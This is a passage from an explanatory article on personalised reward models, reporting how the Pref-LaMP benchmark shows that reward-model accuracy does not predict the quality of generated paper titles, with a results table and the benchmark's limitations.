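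Policy accuracy still doesn't show what a system would write. To test this, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. In each comparison, the preferred title is the researcher's own and the rejected one belongs to a similar paper. The system also writes a title for the abstract, and the researchers measure how many words it shares with the real one. The table gives results for a language model with 7 billion parameters:

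| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Word overlap with the real title (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, with a different training procedure | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Random examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe differed by almost 20 points in accuracy but led to equally good titles. Across all methods, higher reward-model accuracy went with slightly lower word overlap (Kendall correlation between −0.11 and −0.15). Adding examples to the prompt worked best for the two largest language models, but with the smallest it did worse than using no examples.

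Rezk and colleagues also show that an evaluation can easily hide this problem. Their pooled reward model scored the titles it had helped to produce above the language model's unguided titles 99.9% of the time, even though the overlap with the real titles had barely improved.

Pref-LaMP has weaknesses as a test of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it just because it doesn't fit the abstract. This is probably why the pooled model scored 85% without any information about the researcher. A researcher might also be happy with a title that shares few words with their own. These results apply only to reward-guided decoding, and a reward model that is bad at scoring half a sentence may still be useful for choosing between complete answers.
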